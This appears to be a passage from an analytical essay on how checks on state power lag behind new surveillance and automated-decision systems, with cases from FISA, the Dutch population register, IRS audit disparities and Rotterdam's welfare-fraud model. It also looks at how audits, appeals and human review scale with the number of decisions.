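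Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in October 1978, 42 years after 1936. The act required officials to get an order from a special court before wiretapping suspected foreign agents inside the country. The inquiry influenced the legislation, since the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978), a record of hearings on the bill, reprints the inquiry's findings on intrusive techniques and political abuse.

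The new court sat in secret and normally heard only the government's side. In 2006 it began approving the collection of most Americans' telephone records, which the public learned about from a leak in 2013. The Supreme Court had also limited *Katz* in 1979, when it ruled that police needed no warrant to obtain the numbers a person dialled, because the caller had already shared them with the telephone company. A law written for taps on individual lines gave weak protection once computers could store and search everyone's records.

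### The Dutch population register

Before the Second World War, each municipality in the Netherlands kept a card for every resident, recording their address, family and religion. Officials used the cards for ordinary administration under an elected government. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who supervised the registers, also wanted a compulsory identity card, but the government rejected the idea in early 1940 as foreign to Dutch tradition.

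Germany invaded that May. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with a Jewish grandparent to register, and municipal officials could check the forms against the religion recorded on their own cards. Lentz's office compiled the results centrally and designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. Everyone aged 15 or over had to carry one, and Jews' cards were marked with a large J. Amsterdam city officials drew a map with dots showing where Jewish residents lived. Deportations to the extermination camps began in July 1942.

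No Dutch institution stopped the German occupiers. The government was in exile in London, and parliament no longer met. In January 1942 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review whether the occupiers' decrees were lawful. Resistance groups forged some 80,000 identity cards, but an official could expose a forgery by comparing it with the register, so in March 1943 resistance members attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives. They destroyed only part of the records, and the Germans executed twelve of the attackers. The attack probably saved many people, but it came eight months after the deportations began.

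About 75% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with roughly 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Historians regard the register as one reason for the difference, because it made people easier to find and false papers easier to detect, but they disagree about how much it explains. The Netherlands also had a harsher occupation government than its neighbours, a compliant civil service and few places to hide. Survival rates varied a good deal between Dutch towns with the same kind of register, so the zeal of the local police and the help people could find must have mattered too.

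Dutch officials built the register lawfully, and a faster court or a better audit before 1940 would have found little wrong with it. After the Germans took it over, no Dutch court or legislature was able or willing to stop them. The most reliable protection would have been not to record religion, or to destroy those entries before the Germans arrived. However, a government that doesn't record religion or ethnicity also finds it harder to discover whether its software treats minorities unfairly.

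### What produced the checks

| New power | Start | Binding check | Lag | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting railway rates | 1906 | Court review of the ICC's record, 1913 | 7 years | Lawsuits by railways |
| New Deal agencies | 1933 | Administrative Procedure Act, 1946 | 13 years | Organised lawyers; a party that expected to lose power |
| Pollution and safety rules based on complex science | 1970 | Closer court review, 1971 | 1 year | Lawsuits by citizens and companies |
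| Warrantless wiretapping | 1928 | *Katz*, 1967, and statute, 1968 | 39–40 years | Lawsuits by criminal defendants |
| Domestic intelligence | 1936 | Surveillance act, 1978 | 42 years | Leaks, press reports and a Senate inquiry |
| Dutch registration of Jews | 1941 | None in time | – | – |

In the American cases, checks came within 13 years when the state used its power openly on people who could organise and hire lawyers, but took about 40 years when it acted in secret, mostly against individuals. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and secrecy may not be the only cause, because judges and legislators are also reluctant to interfere with national security. The welfare cases do fit the pattern. Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefit rules lasted two to six years, and their victims received at least some official demand that they could show to a lawyer or a reporter. Someone whom a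 police database ranks as suspicious is more like a person whose phone is tapped.

War mostly helped the state. It interrupted work on the Administrative Procedure Act and gave Roosevelt a reason to lift the ban on wiretaps. Scandals led to laws governing the intelligence agencies, but only after people obtained documents the agencies wanted to keep secret. Litigation played a part in almost every case, and its results depended on who could afford to sue. The railways won in the Supreme Court within ten years of the ICC's creation, while the law on wiretaps changed because a gambler appealed his conviction.

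### Why the past may be a poor guide

These lags come mostly from a country whose courts and elections survived. As with the famous welfare scandals, the sample leaves out failures that never ended, because a country that never brings its wiretaps under law has no lag to measure. The Dutch case partly corrects this bias, but a foreign invasion destroyed the checks there, so it doesn't show how often an elected government uses such records to dismantle checks from within.

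Even the successes are not very reassuring. The Supreme Court did not require a warrant to listen to calls until 1967, 39 years after *Olmstead*. Wiretapping technology changed slowly enough in that time that a rule about telephone lines was still useful in 1968. If a law on AI took as long, the systems it described would probably have been out of use for decades.

AI could also shorten the lag by helping overseers in ways that the punch card did not. The Social Security Board used its machines to find workers, who could not use them to examine the Board. The photocopier was a rare exception, since it let the burglars in Pennsylvania send the same files to several newspapers. If language models make long records as easy to read as Caputo hopes, the procedures of 1946 might become quicker and more useful.

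How much AI helps overseers depends on whether they have the records. The Church Committee took about 15 months to investigate and publish its main reports, and software that could search and summarise the files might have saved it much of that time. But it would not have shortened the 39 years before the inquiry, when Congress did not seriously ask to see the files.

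## Which checks grow with the number of decisions

When an agency makes ten times as many decisions, some checks on it need about ten times as much work to keep up, while others need hardly any more. A tribunal hears one person's case at a time, so its work rises with the number of people who appeal. An auditor who examines the software behind those cases covers everyone it affects, however many there are. Caputo expects oversight costs to grow more slowly than the number of decisions because overseers can often reuse one evaluation of a system for all the decisions it makes.

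| Check | How its cost rises with the number of decisions | What it does for someone wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | With every decision | May catch the error before it does harm |
| Individual appeal | With the number of people who appeal | Can overturn the refusal |
| Ombudsman | With complaints, though an inquiry into a whole scheme costs about the same at any volume | Can recommend a remedy |
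| Class action (one lawsuit for everyone with the same complaint) | Slowly, mostly through handling more claimants | Can win money for the whole group |
| Automatic logging | With every decision, but very cheaply | Preserves evidence |
| Random-sample audit | Hardly at all | Nothing directly |
| Press investigation | Hardly at all | Nothing directly |
| Legal limits set in advance | Hardly at all | May prevent the refusal or give grounds to challenge it |

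### A benefit agency that speeds up

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 benefit decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong. It then buys software, makes a million decisions a year and gets 2% wrong. Its error rate has more than halved, but it now wrongs 20,000 people a year instead of 5,000.

If one in ten of those people appeals, appeals rise from 500 a year to 2,000. A tribunal that can hear 600 a year could handle the old caseload, but now it falls another 1,400 cases behind every year. After three years its backlog is 4,200 cases, or seven years' work. The backlog would be smaller if some people gave up because of the wait, so a short waiting list doesn't prove that a tribunal is keeping up.

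Human sign-off has the same problem. If each decision takes five minutes to review, an agency needs about five full-time officials to review 100,000 decisions a year, and about 50 to review a million. If it still has only five officials when it reaches a million, they can spend just 30 seconds on each decision.

An auditor who only wants to know the error rate can draw decisions at random and re-examine them. The number needed is roughly

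n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the error rate, m is the margin of error and 1.96 is the figure for 95% confidence. To estimate a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point, the auditor needs about 3,000 cases. The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, and correcting for it would change the answer by only about 3% even at the lower volume. The error rate matters more. The agency's old 5% rate would have taken nearly 7,000 cases to estimate with the same precision, so this audit became cheaper as the agency sped up.

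However, the 3,000 sampled cases will contain only about 60 wrong decisions, and the other 19,940 or so people wronged that year will hear nothing. The auditor must also judge cases very accurately. An auditor who wrongly marks 1% of sound decisions as errors will report an error rate of about 3% instead of 2%.

Small groups need samples of their own. If 1% of claimants are refugees, a sample of about 3,000 claimants will include about 30 of them. The auditor should expect to find no errors or one among those 30 if the refugees' error rate is average, and only one or two if it is three times the average. That difference is too small to tell the two rates apart. Measuring ten groups as precisely as the whole would take ten samples of about 3,000 each.

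Auditing takes more work as the number of systems grows, even if the number of decisions makes no difference. American agencies list 445 high-impact uses of AI. If each produced individual decisions, auditing them all this way would mean re-examining more than 1.3 million cases.

Logs can help an agency find and compensate the people harmed by a fault that an audit uncovers. Suppose 36 of the 60 errors have the same cause, such as software that ignores letters sent in as photographs. That fault probably harmed about 12,000 people that year. If the software recorded every document it left out, as Niu proposes, the agency could list most of them and reopen their cases. Otherwise it would have to search a million files or wait for people to complain. The log would also have to record the version of the software and the input it received. Thornhill, writing for Contestability, asks about both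 in the case of the IRS's fraud agent. A log is cheap to keep, but it works as a check only if someone outside the team that runs the system reads it.

Legislatures can limit a system before it makes its first decision, and setting the limit takes the same work however many decisions follow. But somebody still has to notice when an agency breaks the limit. Australian law already based benefits on fortnightly income, and the government ignored that rule for more than four years under Robodebt.

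### An official who signs every decision

Many laws rely on human sign-off, the check whose workload grows fastest with the number of decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world, more than half of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software. An agency can get around these by having an official approve whatever the software recommends. Others require that officials be free to override the software. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that officials can disagree with the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

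Green concludes that people can't reliably check automated advice. They tend to defer to it even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In an early London trial of live face recognition, officers judged about three times as many of the system's matches to be correct as actually were. Explaining a system's recommendations doesn't seem to help much. In several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

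Officials who override the software often make things worse. American judges regularly reject a risk score's advice to release a defendant before trial, which puts more people in jail. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that oversight works, although some regulators treat a very low rate as a sign that it is failing.

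Green's second objection, a political one, is that requiring a human in the process reassures the public that a doubtful system is safe and shifts the blame for failures from the managers who bought the system to the junior official who signed. The EU's AI Act tries to deal with automation bias directly by expecting overseers to stay aware of it, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the legal implications of this approach. But Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine, so awareness alone may not achieve much.

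Later evidence is more favourable to human review. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment on how social-service workers used an algorithm. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm led them to pay more attention to information that complemented its score. Simulations based on the experiment suggest that workers using the algorithm would be more efficient and fairer than the algorithm alone. Green also mentions a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff caught many of an algorithm's errors.

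These findings can be reconciled if reviewers are useful because they know something the software doesn't. A social worker discussing a family has information beyond the score. An official with 30 seconds and a summary written by the same software has almost none, and will probably approve whatever it recommends. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in benefits adjudication and suggests that generative AI may also reduce the variation between adjudicators. That is fairer to claimants with identical facts as long as the shared answer is right, but if the AI has misread the rule, more adjudicators will make the same mistake.

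An agency can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. A benefit agency could slip 200 files with known errors into its reviewers' normal queue, making sure that no real claimant was affected. If the reviewers caught 120, the agency would know that they catch about 60% of such errors, give or take seven percentage points. This test costs about the same however many decisions the agency makes, and a regulator could require it.

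The agency could also review fewer cases and choose them better. Lollo and Wallace (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors through Predictive Modeling*, have registered a randomised trial of this in SNAP, the American food-stamp programme. In the control group, staff choose cases using the state's existing rules, which give priority to benefits above $400 and leave some choice to the reviewer. In the other group, a predictive model chooses them. Selective review limits staff workload, but a model that looks for overpayments will do little to help people who are underpaid.

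Green would rather have institutions oversee algorithms than rely on an official to check decisions at the end of the process. An agency would first have to justify the system in writing, with evidence that any human review it relies on works. It could use the system only after the public had seen the justification and a democratic body had approved it. The work this requires depends on the number of systems, not the number of decisions.

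### Racial disparities in American tax audits

Some faults are invisible in any single case. A taxpayer who gets an audit letter may have made a mistake on her return, so her appeal would show nothing wrong with how the IRS chose her. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found a racial disparity in who was audited by studying about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits.

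The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person was Black. Because such estimates can be biased, they calculated a range for the disparity instead of a single figure, and checked their assumptions on a group of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other government records. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. For the 2014 tax year, it audited an estimated 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers, compared with about 0.4% of others.

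Much of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim it, which partly explains the gap, but Black claimants were also 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

To find out why, the researchers needed to know about errors on returns that the IRS's software would not have picked. They had nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which avoid the selective labels problem. They used these to simulate different ways of choosing EITC claimants for audit:

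- If the software looks for the most underreported tax of any kind, it audits Black claimants less often than others.
- If it looks only for wrongly claimed credits, as the IRS's main programme for these audits does, it audits Black claimants more often.

The largest underreporters in this group have substantial business income and hide enough of it to appear poor. They are disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often seem to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim. The disparity therefore came largely from a policy decision on what the software should look for. Changing that decision would detect more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more because checking a business's accounts takes longer than checking where a child lives.

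This finding depended on a costly programme of random audits, which examine returns almost line by line, and on the IRS's willingness to share data with outside researchers. Individual appeals could hardly have produced it.

### The IRS's response

Elzayn and colleagues first released the study in January 2023. That May, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in a letter that the agency's early findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers disproportionately. In a second letter in September, the IRS (2023) said its continuing work had validated the study's general findings, and promised far fewer mail audits of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live.

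The IRS responded quickly compared with the agencies in the welfare scandals, and no court had to order it to. But the researchers found similar disparities in data going back to 2010, so the problem had probably lasted at least 13 years when the IRS acknowledged it.

*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, shows that the responsible division started 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607. The division started 160,107 other audits, up from 64,526, so the total hardly changed. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots of machine-learning alternatives, one of which looks at business expenses.

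Halving the number of EITC audits reduces the harm but doesn't necessarily make the selection fairer. If the IRS had audited 3% of Black claimants and 1% of others, halving both rates would leave Black claimants three times as likely to be audited. The overall gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers should still shrink. According to a GAO report, one academic study attributed 78% of that gap to EITC audits. Cutting them by 53% could therefore close about 40% of the gap, if the replacement audits fell equally on everyone.

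The inspector general mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. Managers planned to wait until most of the audits had closed and then estimate the racial make-up of the people audited, but they hadn't decided what to do with the results. The IRS agreed to define measures and to monitor audit selection every year.

The IRS may have fewer resources for this work. In December 2024, Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* warned that expected budget cuts could derail the effort. The following year, the agency lost tens of thousands of employees and opened over 120,000 fewer audits, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Fewer Black taxpayers may be audited as a result, but that wouldn't show whether the selection has become fairer.

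### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists can also examine a whole system, if they can get hold of it. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how reporters examined the model with WIRED magazine. They found it discriminated by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood, and experts told them it did little better than choosing people at random.

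The reporters needed the code, the trained model and its training data. They sent over 100 information requests across a dozen countries and contacted dozens of cities. Only Rotterdam shared its code, and it released the model when it faced possible court action. The reporters got the training data because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts they sent, according to Feathers (2023) in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*.

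The investigation explained the model very well, but Rotterdam had already paused it in 2021. An article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund website reports that the city did so after government-backed external auditors found that people couldn't tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The oversight lag was therefore about four years, and the public waited another two for a full explanation.

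A press investigation takes about the same amount of work whether a model scores 3,000 people or three million, but two years of work produced a full account of only one city's model. Reporters also can't choose their cases at random. Rotterdam received the most scrutiny because it was the most open, which gives other cities a reason to refuse reporters' requests for information.

American reporters and campaigners have run into the same obstacles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked agencies about a commercial fraud-detection system called Fraudcaster. Many never replied. Others supplied contracts that required the vendor to test the system, but withheld the test results as confidential or proprietary.

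### Auditors who use AI

Audit offices can use AI to read far more documents than their staff could. Brazil's federal audit court, for example, runs a program called Alice that reads newly published government tenders and alerts auditors to signs of irregularity. These alerts may let auditors stop a bad contract before the government signs it. But like the flags that the Indian tax department was slow to act on, alerts create work, and they protect public money only if auditors have time to follow them up.

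The GAO used a language model on a smaller scale for *Tax Regulations* (2026), its report on how the Treasury and the IRS write tax rules. The model summarised public comments on what the IRS should work on. It found five themes, including affordable housing and the taxation of digital assets, and the GAO checked that the IRS's plan dealt with all of them. This probably saved little work, because the IRS gets only 51 to 105 such comments for each plan, which one person could read in a few days.

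AI could help much more if auditors used it to find individual victims as well as to estimate an error rate. Suppose an AI checker rereads all million decisions in the hypothetical benefit agency, catching 90% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 3% of the sound ones. It would flag 18,000 wrong decisions and 29,400 sound ones. Most of the flags would be false alarms, but people would have to read only those 47,400 files to find nine-tenths of those the agency had wronged. In a random sample, they would find only 60 of them.

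The auditors would still need the random sample. Without it they wouldn't know that the checker missed 10% of the errors, or whether the missed errors were mostly in one group of claimants. They would also need access to every file and a checker that doesn't miss the same kinds of errors as the agency.

### AI in citizens' hands

People can also use AI to respond to the government. Around 70% of American tax audits in recent years were done by mail, according to Elzayn and colleagues, and a taxpayer who doesn't reply on time generally loses the credit or deduction in question. Lower-income households often struggle to understand the letter, find the documents or get expert help. An AI assistant that explained the letter, listed the documents the IRS needed and drafted a reply could prevent some wrong decisions without adding to the number of appeals.

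AI could also help the people who advise benefit claimants. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) notes that non-profit caseworkers often guide clients through a dozen or more complicated programmes, and examines how a chatbot's accuracy affects the caseworkers' own. But a chatbot that misstates an eligibility rule could lead someone to give up a valid claim, and nobody at the agency would know. Courts have already dealt with AI errors from lawyers. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

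Appeals are harder to scale up than replies. Suppose AI makes appealing so easy that half of the 20,000 people wronged by the benefit agency do it, along with 1% of the 980,000 whose decisions were correct. The tribunal would get 19,800 appeals, about half of them justified. It can hear 600 a year, so the hearings alone would take 33 years. The queue used to be short mainly because the difficulty of appealing discouraged people, including many who had been wronged.

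The effect of a long queue of appeals depends on who holds the money in the meantime. If the agency must keep paying a benefit until the tribunal rules, the queue costs it money, so it has a reason to settle obvious errors itself and fix whatever caused them. If it can withhold the money, as the IRS typically does when it audits a return before paying the refund, the delay hurts the claimant and the agency has less reason to hurry. AI-written appeals are therefore more likely to get the state's errors corrected when payments continue during the appeal, and more likely to overwhelm the tribunal when they don't. A tribunal could also group appeals that raise the same point and decide one of them for all, which the Australian tribunal did not do with Robodebt.

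AI can draft a hundred information requests in minutes, but more requests won't help if an agency can ignore them or withhold the answers as a vendor's trade secret. EPIC failed to get Fraudcaster's test results, and better-written letters wouldn't have changed that. Extra requests may even delay replies to people who asked for something the agency would have released.

### AI-written comments on tax rules

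The best-documented flood is of public comments on proposed American tax rules. In a random sample of ten such rules, the GAO found that half had received 11 comments or fewer. A rule on digital assets that the IRS proposed in August 2023 received 44,821. Some commenters said they had used AI to write theirs, while others complained that AI submissions had "spammed" the agency and would drown out their own concerns. The IRS has no way of identifying AI-written comments, so nobody knows how many it received.

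Large comment campaigns are not new. A rule on clean hydrogen drew 29,989 comments that year, after interest groups gave their members templates to copy. Software can group near-identical letters so that an official can deal with them together, but AI writes a different letter for each person even when they all make the same point. IRS officials say they must consider every unique comment, whether a person or AI wrote it.

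So far, the volume of comments has not blocked the rulemaking process. Officials told the GAO that they had enough staff at the time and that the number of comments did not substantially delay either rule. The IRS issued the digital-asset rule in two parts in 2024. Congress and the president cancelled the second part the following spring through the ordinary political process, so the cancellation is little evidence of how well the IRS handled the comments. The next surge in comments may be harder to manage because the IRS now has far fewer staff.

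Comments are also easier to handle in bulk than appeals. The law requires an agency to consider the relevant points people raise, but not to count comments as votes or give each person a separate decision. If 44,821 comments make 50 arguments, the agency needs 50 good answers. AI could sort comments by argument, although the IRS had no such tool in January 2026 and its lawyers weren't sure that using one would meet the legal requirements. An official would have to check a random sample of the sorted comments, because the most useful comment may be the only one that makes its point. For example, a small firm might have noticed that a reporting deadline falls before the required data exists.

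The GAO recommended that the IRS write a policy for mass and AI-assisted comments. The Treasury agreed with only two of the report's six recommendations, and the GAO cannot make it adopt the rest.

### Independence, access and the power to order a remedy

Better tools don't give overseers the right to use them. Elzayn and colleagues could study racial disparities because the IRS let them see confidential records and some of its own staff joined the research. The Treasury reviewed the results to make sure they disclosed no confidential information. The arrangement depended on the agency's consent, and an agency that expected an embarrassing answer could refuse. Giving outside auditors a legal right to data, models and test results would remove that choice.

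Legislatures have often declined to create such rights. In 2021, more than 30 Michigan legislators sponsored a bill to have an independent expert audit MiDAS, the system that had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Feathers reports that the bill never got out of committee. Ten years after the system's launch, a lawyer who represented its victims still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

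An overseer's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss it. An audit office isn't independent in practice if the agency it inspects supplies its AI or chooses which data it receives.

Overseers also need the power to get errors corrected. In the benefit example, an auditor used a sample to find a fault and a log to identify 12,000 people it had harmed. If the auditor can only recommend that the agency reopen their cases, and the agency refuses, each person has to appeal. At 600 hearings a year, the tribunal would need 20 years to hear them all. A legislature could prevent this by passing a law, before the system goes live, that requires the agency to reopen every case affected by a fault an independent audit confirms.
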